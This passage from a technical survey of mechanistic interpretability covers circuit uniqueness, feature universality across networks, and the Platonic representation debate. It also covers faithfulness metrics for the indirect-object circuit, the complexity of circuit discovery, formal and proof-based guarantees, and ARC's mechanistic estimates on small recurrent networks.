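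Another safeguard is to test the map on data it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, the flexible maps failed. The test is sensible because a map that has only memorised which activations go with which names is little evidence about the network. The choice of interventions matters for the same reason. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that a claim of abstraction is only as strong as the set of interventions it covers.

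These restrictions rule out the worst cases, but they don't make the answer unique. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables directly to groups of neurons, with no flexible map over the whole layer, and still found 159 matches.

### Counting characters along a curve

Sometimes two descriptions differ without conflicting. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described an example in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku text with lines of a fixed width and studied how it predicts the next line break. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

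A dictionary of features shows a family of detectors, each active over a range of character counts. The ranges overlap, so a count of 40 might activate one feature strongly and its neighbour weakly. The researchers also averaged the model's activations for each count and found that the averages lay along a winding curve in about six dimensions. If $\gamma(t)$ is the point on the curve for a count of $t$, $f_i(t)$ the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction, the two descriptions are related by

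$$\gamma(t) \approx \sum_i f_i(t)\,d_i.$$

The features mark positions along the curve. Adding a character can be described either as activating slightly different features or as moving the activation a little further along the curve.

The next step is shorter to describe using the curve. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line width, with an offset that makes the match strongest when the line is nearly full. Describing the same operation in terms of features takes a large table of how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature.

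A bigger dictionary could place more features along the same curve. Some feature splitting may therefore reflect how finely a dictionary divides a continuous quantity, and if so, there would be no true number of features to find. The curve is a better candidate for an atom here, because its shape doesn't depend on the dictionary. But this argument works only where the features lie on a simple shape, and nobody has suggested one that would account for "Einstein" and "scientist".

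### Equivalent descriptions

One reply to the problem of multiple descriptions, suggested by the line-length example, is that many of them may be translations of each other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can check every network, so researchers generate variants of a model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. They then test whether the model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of another model. The score is high when this comparison does not distinguish the two models.

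The test used six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. For each algorithm, 100 transformers were built to implement it. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the method detected the broad difference in approach.

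This reply allows for atoms in a strong sense, but an atom would be whatever all the equivalent descriptions have in common. Finite automata provide a precedent, since three designs for a counter modulo 6 use the same two groups. The reply doesn't work in every case, though. The two readings of the small XOR network are not equivalent, because they predict different results for the same intervention. The method also compares activations only up to a linear transformation and requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so it is subject to some of the uncertainty it is meant to resolve.

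### Settling for usefulness

A second reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people to predict or control a network. Engineers use different maps of the same city for drains and for bus routes. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may be unnecessary if researchers state what an explanation is for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them.

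This policy is reasonable, but it gives up the idea of atoms in the strong sense, because it treats a part as a convenient unit for some purpose, and a different purpose may require different parts. It also carries a practical risk, since two explanations can be equally useful on familiar inputs but conflict on unfamiliar ones.

### Parts that training builds together

The remaining possibility is to use information about a network that current methods ignore. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem by assuming that the inputs are varied enough. A network's training history might supply the missing information, because two mechanisms that are now active together may have formed at different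 times.

*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from a Darwinian picture in which circuits are "units of selection", so the pieces of a circuit survive or disappear together during training. A researcher could then find pieces that training selects together and call each such group a circuit.

Grokking offers some support, because weight decay removed the memorised answers from the modular addition network but left the rotation algorithm. That difference doesn't depend on which dictionary a researcher uses. But Nanda and colleagues could separate the two mechanisms only because they already knew the algorithm.

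Of the three replies, this one comes closest to preserving the circuits programme's original idea of atoms, provided that the groups turn out to have sharp boundaries. So far it is a proposal without a working definition. CarolusRenniusVitellius came to think that the Darwinian picture presupposes answers to the hardest questions, since its predictions change greatly with what counts as a circuit and as its environment. Two separate mechanisms that help with the same examples might grow and shrink together, and would then look like one. Further training on examples that need only one of them could separate them, but the division would then depend on which examples the researcher chose.

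## Do different networks learn the same parts?

A second network can help show which features are real when one researcher's dictionary contains a feature that another's lacks. A part that forms again in a separately trained network is less likely to be a product of one method or one run. Whether networks share parts also determines whether researchers can compile the catalogue that *Zoom In* described or must study every model afresh. Olah and colleagues illustrated the second possibility by imagining a world in which every species had cells with completely different organelles. A general science of cells might make little sense there.

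Two networks can resemble each other in several ways. They may represent inputs similarly overall, so that both place a poodle closer to a terrier than to a lorry. They may contain the same individual features, such as a poodle detector. Or they may build that detector from the same earlier features with the same weights. Overall similarity does not show that two networks share features, and networks that share features may compute them with different circuits.

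### Similar representations overall

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and text are two sets of shadows of the same world.

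Their mathematical argument concerns models that learn which observations tend to occur together. In an idealised case, the inner product of two representations ends up measuring how much more often two events $a$ and $b$ occur together than chance would predict:

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c.$$

Apart from the constant $c$, the right-hand side depends on the world and not on the type of data. But this holds only if every picture and caption captures an event completely. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that words may not convey a total eclipse.

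To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten pictures that a vision model placed nearest to the picture and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the caption, then counted how many of those pictures and captions belonged to the same pairs. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. They left open whether this counts as strong alignment.

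Two papers in 2026 found the evidence weaker than it had seemed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with a model's size even when there is nothing to find. Wide layers produce chance similarities when the sample is small, and deep models offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. They corrected for both by shuffling the captions, repeating the whole analysis, and finding a threshold $\tau$ that shuffled data rarely exceed. The corrected score is

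$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\Big).$$

If $\tau$ is 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure that compares all the similarities among inputs at once, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

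In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then questioned what "neighbour" means in a collection of 1,024 pictures. The nearest picture to a red sports car might be any other vehicle, because the collection has nothing closer. With millions of candidates, a vision model can find a car in the same pose and a language model can find a caption about the same make of car, so the two neighbours no longer match.

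| Overlap between one vision model and one language model | 1,024 candidates | 15 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest neighbours | 13.5% | 0.8% |
| Single nearest neighbour | 5.8% | 0.1% |

In the larger collections, two vision models or two language models still had overlaps of 35–62%, so the measure itself had not failed. Agreement between vision and language models also stayed stable when the neighbourhood was set to the nearest 1% of candidates, so that it grew with the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that the upward trend does not continue for recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests, although it partly continues on tests closer to next-word prediction.

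The hypothesis still has defenders. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies models that learn by predicting one view of something from another. It proves that models trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the data depict the same world and the paired views relate the same states of it. Its text encoder, with 109 million parameters, aligned better with vision than language models 660 times its size did. This suggests that the low scores of language models may be due more to next-word prediction than to any limit on convergence.

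Even perfect scores on these measures would not show that two networks share parts. Rotating a network's activations leaves every distance between inputs unchanged, so each input could have the same nearest neighbours in both networks even if they had no neuron in common. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity scores cannot distinguish networks that represent the same thing from networks that track different things that happen to occur together.

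### The same individual features

*Zoom In* raised a similar worry about single features, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs would be highly correlated. As evidence that networks share features, it reported curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. The researchers also saw some of these low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They had studied curve detectors closely enough to rule out many lookalikes, but they called the evidence anecdotal because they had not compared networks systematically. Both features also come from early layers, where similarities between networks are most expected.

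Comparing networks with brains is a more demanding test. Neuroscientists already believed that brains contain curve detectors, so finding them in a network was not much of a surprise. But the researchers had not expected high-low frequency detectors before finding them in networks, and in 2020 some neuroscientists suggested that brains might have them too. In *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2023), Ding, Tran and colleagues described cells in which two parts of the visual field follow different rules. These cells resemble high-low frequency detectors in having two unlike sides. The resemblance is encouraging, but it concerns one early visual feature and does not show that the cells compute it as the networks do.

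For language models, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, made a systematic comparison. They took five copies of GPT-2 that differed in their random starting weights and recorded every neuron on 100 million tokens. For each neuron $i$ in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron $j$ in each of the other four copies, $m$. They then subtracted the best correlation with randomly mixed neurons, $\bar\rho$:

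$$\varrho_i = \frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}\Big).$$

A neuron whose best matches average 0.8, against 0.25 for the random mixtures, scores 0.55. The researchers counted a neuron as universal if it scored above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was also a little over 1% in Pythia-160M, and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. The copies had the same architecture and training data, which makes matching neurons more likely.

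The neurons that recurred usually had clear meanings. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Others responded to medical text, to places in Canada, or to any token that follows a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later stages of training, and that removing them significantly raised the loss.

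Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit. But a neuron can be easy to interpret without having a counterpart in other networks. One network might have a neuron for cars while another has separate neurons for taxis and vans, and none of them would correlate strongly enough to count as universal. Cammarata's finding that most neurons have one main job is therefore compatible with only 1% of neurons being universal. If both results hold, though, a catalogue of one model's neurons would be of limited use for another model.

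The copies were more alike in how they organised their neurons. In all five copies of the medium GPT-2, neurons that raise the scores of a coherent set of words, such as years, became more common from about halfway through the network. Near the very end, neurons that lower such scores outnumbered them. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

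Features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) match better than neurons, but only after some selection. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each feature in one model with the feature in another model most correlated with it on the same text, then tested whether the paired features had a similar geometric arrangement. Their main measure finds the weighted combinations of each model's coordinates that correlate most strongly, so rotating either model's coordinates doesn't change the result.

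For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195. Before scoring, the researchers discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no strongly activating word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remained, so the scores describe only the part of the two dictionaries that matches best. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the SAEs, because two SAEs trained on the same network also learn many different features.

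*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) offers one reason features can look different across runs. In models ranging from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70m, feature directions from different runs did not match until the researchers rotated one model to fit the other. Rotation is a plausible explanation for the residual stream, where rotating the whole space need not change what the model does. It cannot explain why so few MLP neurons match, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and so fixes the axes.

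### The same circuits

The induction head is the best-known circuit that recurs across language models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for this kind of consistency in more specialised circuits. They followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. One of their four tasks was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The models that learned it did so in much the same way:

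1. Induction heads, and in most models heads that detect repeated words, register that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

The researchers measured how much of the model's preference for "Mary" depended on each step. To get a score, they removed the influence of one group of heads on the next step and divided the effect by the effect of removing everything that could have influenced that step. If the two effects were 3 and 5, the score would be 60%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed stable through the rest of training.

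The heads that carried out these steps were less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, yet the model could still do the task. Another head, which predicts the next item in a sequence, weakened towards the end of training as a head six layers later took over. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks.

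So a circuit's algorithm can stay the same while the components that carry it out change. This result covers only simple tasks and one family of models trained on the same data, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks might allow a wider range of algorithms. They also compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs, which doesn't show whether two models perform a step with similar weights. *Zoom In* had proposed testing this by finding matching features across several layers of several networks and checking that the same pattern of weights connects them.

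Other evidence suggests that the details often differ. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared copies of Pythia-14M trained on the same text in the same order from different random starting weights. Their ability to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words developed almost identically, but the attention heads most responsible for it were in different layers in different copies. Networks trained on group operations likewise used different irreducible representations from run to run. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models of programming code, argues that universality is several questions with different answers.

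### Comparing networks before interpreting them

All these comparisons of circuits require someone to work out what at least one network is doing. The test by Sun and Toneva, which compares each network with altered variants of itself, does not require anyone to state either interpretation. Each round checks, for both networks in turn, whether the network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If $s$ counts how often the variant was closer over $n$ rounds, the score, which they call congruity, is

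$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons, ten for each network. If the variant is closer in ten of the 20, the test cannot distinguish the two networks and congruity is 1. If the variant is closer in 19, congruity is 0.1.

After calibrating the method on hand-built transformers, Sun and Toneva applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with John and Mary. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Earlier circuit analyses had likewise found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a somewhat different one in the Pythia models. For instance, copy-suppression heads help in Pythia but hurt performance in the original GPT-2 circuit.

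If the method is reliable, researchers could interpret a small model and use the score to decide whether their explanation also applies to a larger one. But models in the same family share training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. Two pairs from different families also scored unexpectedly high, and the researchers could not explain why. The test also relied on the earlier analyses to identify the components outside each circuit.

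### How much carries over

The evidence is strongest for overall similarity between networks, although vision and language models are similar only at the level of broad categories. There is also evidence of shared features, but only for a minority of neurons and for a larger but selected set of SAE features. The evidence does not support the claim that networks generally contain the same circuits with the same weights.

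The evidence better supports an intermediate claim, that related networks often solve simple tasks by the same steps. Barez and colleagues reach a similar view in their survey. They treat shared algorithms as the weak form of universality and shared representations as the strong form, and they consider the evidence for the strong form fragile. A catalogue based on current evidence could therefore include induction heads, name-movers and curve detectors. Researchers could use it to decide which components to look for in a new model, but not to predict their locations or weights.

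## How much of a network's behaviour do circuits account for?

A circuit that recurs across networks may still explain only part of what any of them does. The most studied circuit in a language model handles sentences that mention Mary once and John twice, where the model has to predict that John gave a drink to Mary. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They built 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them, and the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's.

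The researchers worked backwards from the prediction. They took the signal that one head sends to a later part of the model, replaced it with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the preference for "Mary" fell. This technique, called path patching, led them to 26 heads of seven kinds:

| Kind of head | What it does |
|---|---|
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it |
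| Negative name mover | Attends to a name and lowers its score |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token | Attends from the second "John" to the first |
| Previous token | Marks the word after the first "John" |
| Induction | Uses that mark to detect that "John" has appeared before |

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, but the position has the larger effect. The induction heads also have an unusual role here, because they signal a repetition instead of continuing it.

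### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if it does the task as well as the whole model. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on sentences with three different names. These averages preserve the grammar but not which name was repeated. The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference, or about 3.10 out of 3.56.

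This figure overstates how much the circuit explains, because the researchers left all the MLP layers in place. When they removed every MLP after the first, the model could not do the task. The 26 heads therefore account for nearly all of what attention contributes to the task, but the rest of the mechanism is unexplained.

A faithful circuit can also miss parts that the model uses. When the researchers removed the three name movers, the preference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. A complete circuit should respond to such damage as the model does. If $F$ is the average preference for the right name, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the model, then

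$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. This is stricter than the completeness score that Arora and colleagues used for neurons, which removes only the whole circuit.

There are more than 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gap was small for random sets and for sets made up of all the heads of one kind. But when they searched for large gaps by adding one head at a time, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole preference. These sets mixed several kinds of head and had no obvious meaning. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit omits.

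Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. For each head, the researchers found a set of other heads they could remove first, so that then removing the head itself changed the preference by at least 1% of its original size. This requirement is weak because they could choose the most favourable set for each head.

The best evidence for the mechanism came from testing a prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating both names should make it err more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result supports their account of what the circuit does.

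### A score that depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test on the same circuit with small changes to the method:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of averages | Lower |
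| Remove activations at every word position | Lower |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it must leave out something that weakens this effect. The result is awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections, and removing connections tests that description most directly.

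The last row of the table concerns how the score is averaged. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. But the scores for the two sentences are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

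Some of these choices change what the test measures. Setting a head to zero removes everything it contributes, including any signal that the next word should be a name. Setting it to its average over similar sentences keeps that signal. To pass the test with zeros, a circuit must therefore account for why the model produces a name at all, whereas with averages it only has to account for why the model chooses Mary. Neither choice is wrong, but a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher says which was used. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same method. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues were still proposing a common framework for evaluating such claims.

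### Six circuits put to the test

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaced scores with statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform the other on a random example. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is unrelated to the model's original performance. The minimality test checks whether removing each connection in the circuit does more damage than removing a randomly added connection that should be useless.

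The tests covered six circuits. Two came from small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. Researchers had found the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
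| Naming the indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, as in "from the year 1973 to the year 19" | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is harsh because it counts how often the circuit does better than the model, not by how much. A circuit whose preference was 1% too low on every sentence would fail. The failures on minimality are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the circuit that handles years, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

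Still, both GPT-2 circuits in the last two rows matched the model significantly better than random subnetworks with 90% of the model's connections. The two circuits that did best among those from trained models, induction and Python documentation, were small and came from toy transformers. The evidence therefore supports these circuits as rough maps of where a behaviour happens, but the larger ones include connections that don't contribute to the behaviour and omit others that do.

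These results also don't measure how much of a model's whole behaviour circuits explain. The 87% for GPT-2 covers 15 sentence templates. The closest figure for arbitrary prompts is Lindsey and colleagues' estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Automated search

Finding a circuit by hand takes a long time, so Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards, removing each connection in turn and leaving it out if the model's predictions barely change. Other algorithms save time by using gradients to estimate the effect of each removal, or by learning which parts to keep. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues say in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* that earlier methods rely on slow searches or inaccurate approximations. Their method instead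 learns which connections to keep.

Testing these algorithms requires knowing the correct circuit, so Conmy and colleagues used compiled transformers, including one that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. Three algorithms failed to recover the expected circuits. Miller and colleagues found that this was partly due to an error in the expected circuits, which included a connection that carries only the position of each character. Setting this connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with the one from another input, as the algorithms had done, changes nothing because positions are the same in every input. When Miller and colleagues corrected the expected circuits to match the replacement method, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

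Published circuits are also becoming less useful for testing AI systems that do interpretability research, because a system that already knows the published answer can score well without discovering anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes GPT-5's description of the indirect-object circuit, which lists the main kinds of head and cites the published work, though it credits Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, where most of the original team worked.

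### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

No search method is likely to find the smallest faithful circuit quickly in every network. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of ReLU neurons contains a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a given input. This means that a fast algorithm for the problem would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that seem to have none.

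The proof turns a puzzle about acquaintances into a network. Suppose we want to know whether a group contains three people who all know one another. The network has one input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who know each other, and one output neuron. A pair's neuron fires only if the neurons for both people fire, and the output neuron fires only if at least three pair neurons fire. Three pairs involve at least three people, so a circuit that keeps the output on needs at least eight neurons (the input, the output, three people and three pairs). It can be that small only if three people in the group all know one another. Anyone who could always find the smallest circuit could therefore solve this puzzle for groups of any size.

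This network has only four layers, so the difficulty remains even in shallow networks. Some questions are harder still, such as whether a small circuit matches the network on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that many of the problems are hard to approximate.

These results rest mainly on two conjectures, P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1]. The second matters for claims that a problem stays hard even when the circuit is small. Roughly, it means that the time needed to find $k$ people who all know each other in a group of $n$ must grow with $n$ at a rate that depends on $k$. Both conjectures would follow from the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, but they could be true even if that hypothesis is false.

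This kind of hardness concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to search. A network with many redundant components has many faithful circuits, so a search is more likely to find one. But those circuits may be competing explanations, like the thousands that Méloux and colleagues found for logic gates.

Adolfi and colleagues define a more modest target, the quasi-minimal circuit, which is easy to find. It is a faithful circuit that contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. The search adds neurons in any fixed order and looks for one that makes a failing circuit work. Each test halves the range left to search, so a network with 1,000 neurons needs only about ten tests. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing.

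### Circuits with a guarantee

All these tests use a finite set of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, present a method that guarantees agreement between circuit and network over a continuous range of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount at each pixel. They join the network and a copy of the circuit at the input, then use software for verifying neural networks to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance.

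They compared this method with an ordinary search that checks sampled inputs, using both on small image classifiers. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits from the ordinary search stayed within the tolerance over the whole range, depending on the dataset, while every circuit from the new method did. The guaranteed circuits were only slightly larger, averaging about 19 convolutional filters instead of 16 on one set of colour photographs. But the new method took about 50 minutes per search instead of a quarter of a second, and current verification software cannot handle leading models.

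The same paper shows why "minimal" needs a careful definition. Suppose a circuit combines three units with XOR, where one unit outputs $x_2$ and the other two both output $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the circuit computes $x_2$. Removing any one unit breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one unit at a time would keep all three, even though removing both copies of $x_1$ together would leave a single unit that still computes $x_2$. Hadad and colleagues proved that if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, this search won't stop at a circuit that could be reduced by removing several parts together. They also give conditions on the tests that guarantee this property of faithful circuits.

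A guarantee of this kind establishes that a circuit agrees with the network, but the circuit could still be a tangle that nobody understands.

### Understanding as a short proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures understanding of a network by what that understanding allows someone to prove. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of how it works. Someone who does understand it should be able to prove nearly as much with far less calculation.

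One study trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and copied whatever they attended to. On the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, for example, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the rest, so the network outputs 50 by a narrow margin.

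A proof based on this account can skip most inputs. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and each number's attention score does not depend on the others in the sequence. It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. Proofs that use more of the explanation are shorter still:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
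|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |

The networks are 99.9% accurate in every row. The guarantees weaken because a proof must assume the worst about anything it doesn't explain. Each weight matrix deviates slightly from the ideal pattern. These deviations look like noise and mostly cancel in practice, but a short proof cannot show that they cancel, so it must assume they all push towards the wrong answer. The same worst case arises when an adversary chooses which of VPD's supposedly idle subcomponents to leave on.

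Gross and colleagues call this the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models, where such errors compound from one component to the next. Requiring a proof may be too strict, since an engineer can understand a bridge without proving that the tiny errors in its beams won't all add up in the same direction. But the requirement does expose gaps that an average score hides. When Wu and colleagues applied it to networks that had learned group operations, their explanation gave no useful guarantee for about half of the networks.

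### Estimating accuracy without examples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, uses a standard that allows errors to cancel. In its view, explaining why a network performs well means estimating its loss or accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. A poor mechanistic estimate, available before any analysis, is that a network choosing among ten options is right 10% of the time.

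The obvious alternative to a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to run the network on random inputs and count its mistakes. For a network that is 95% accurate, 10,000 inputs typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true figure. ARC asks whether a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate with the same amount of computation.

A stricter measure is surprise accounting, which counts in bits how much about the network remains a coincidence. Checking that a weight is positive, when it could equally have been negative, adds one bit. Any remaining gap between the estimate and the true accuracy adds more. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. By this standard, a long list of checks is not an explanation, because every check adds to the total.

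In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases for these ideas. It consists of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The task ARC has studied most is finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The networks are recurrent and update a few hidden neurons after each number.

The smallest example that ARC describes has two hidden neurons and ten parameters, and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC's analysis led to a version with hand-written weights that is always right. If $h$ and $g$ are the hidden neurons, both starting at zero, then reading a number $x$ changes them to

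$$h' = \max(0,\; x - h + g), \qquad g' = \max(0,\; h - g - x).$$

After the first number, $h - g$ equals $x_0$, whether $x_0$ is positive or negative. After the second, $h - g$ equals $x_1 - x_0$. The network uses this difference as the score for the first position and its negative as the score for the second. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the hidden neurons $(h, g)$ go from (3, 0) to (2, 0), so the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

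The trained network errs on about one input in 13,000. Its two scores differ by $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where the positive coefficients take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they are, to within about one part in 2,000. The checks on individual weights take 14 bits, the comparisons in the four regions take 4, and the near-equalities take 22, for a total of 40. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, and counts the network as fully understood.

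### The network with 432 parameters

The largest network that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters and takes three numbers as input. Even at that size, a check of every region was too long to count as an explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

The next network they studied closely has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. Parts of it are very clear. With the neurons suitably rescaled, neurons 2 and 4 follow approximately

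$$n_2' = n_2 + n_4, \qquad n_4' = \max(0,\; x - n_2 - n_4).$$

Together they keep track of the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative):

| Number read | $n_2$ | $n_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Three more neurons build on these two. Two of these three each use the maximum of the numbers so far, excluding one recent number. If the excluded number is the largest, the maximum becomes the second-largest number. In the sequence 3, 9, 7, the maximum drops to 7 only if the 9 is excluded. ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time.

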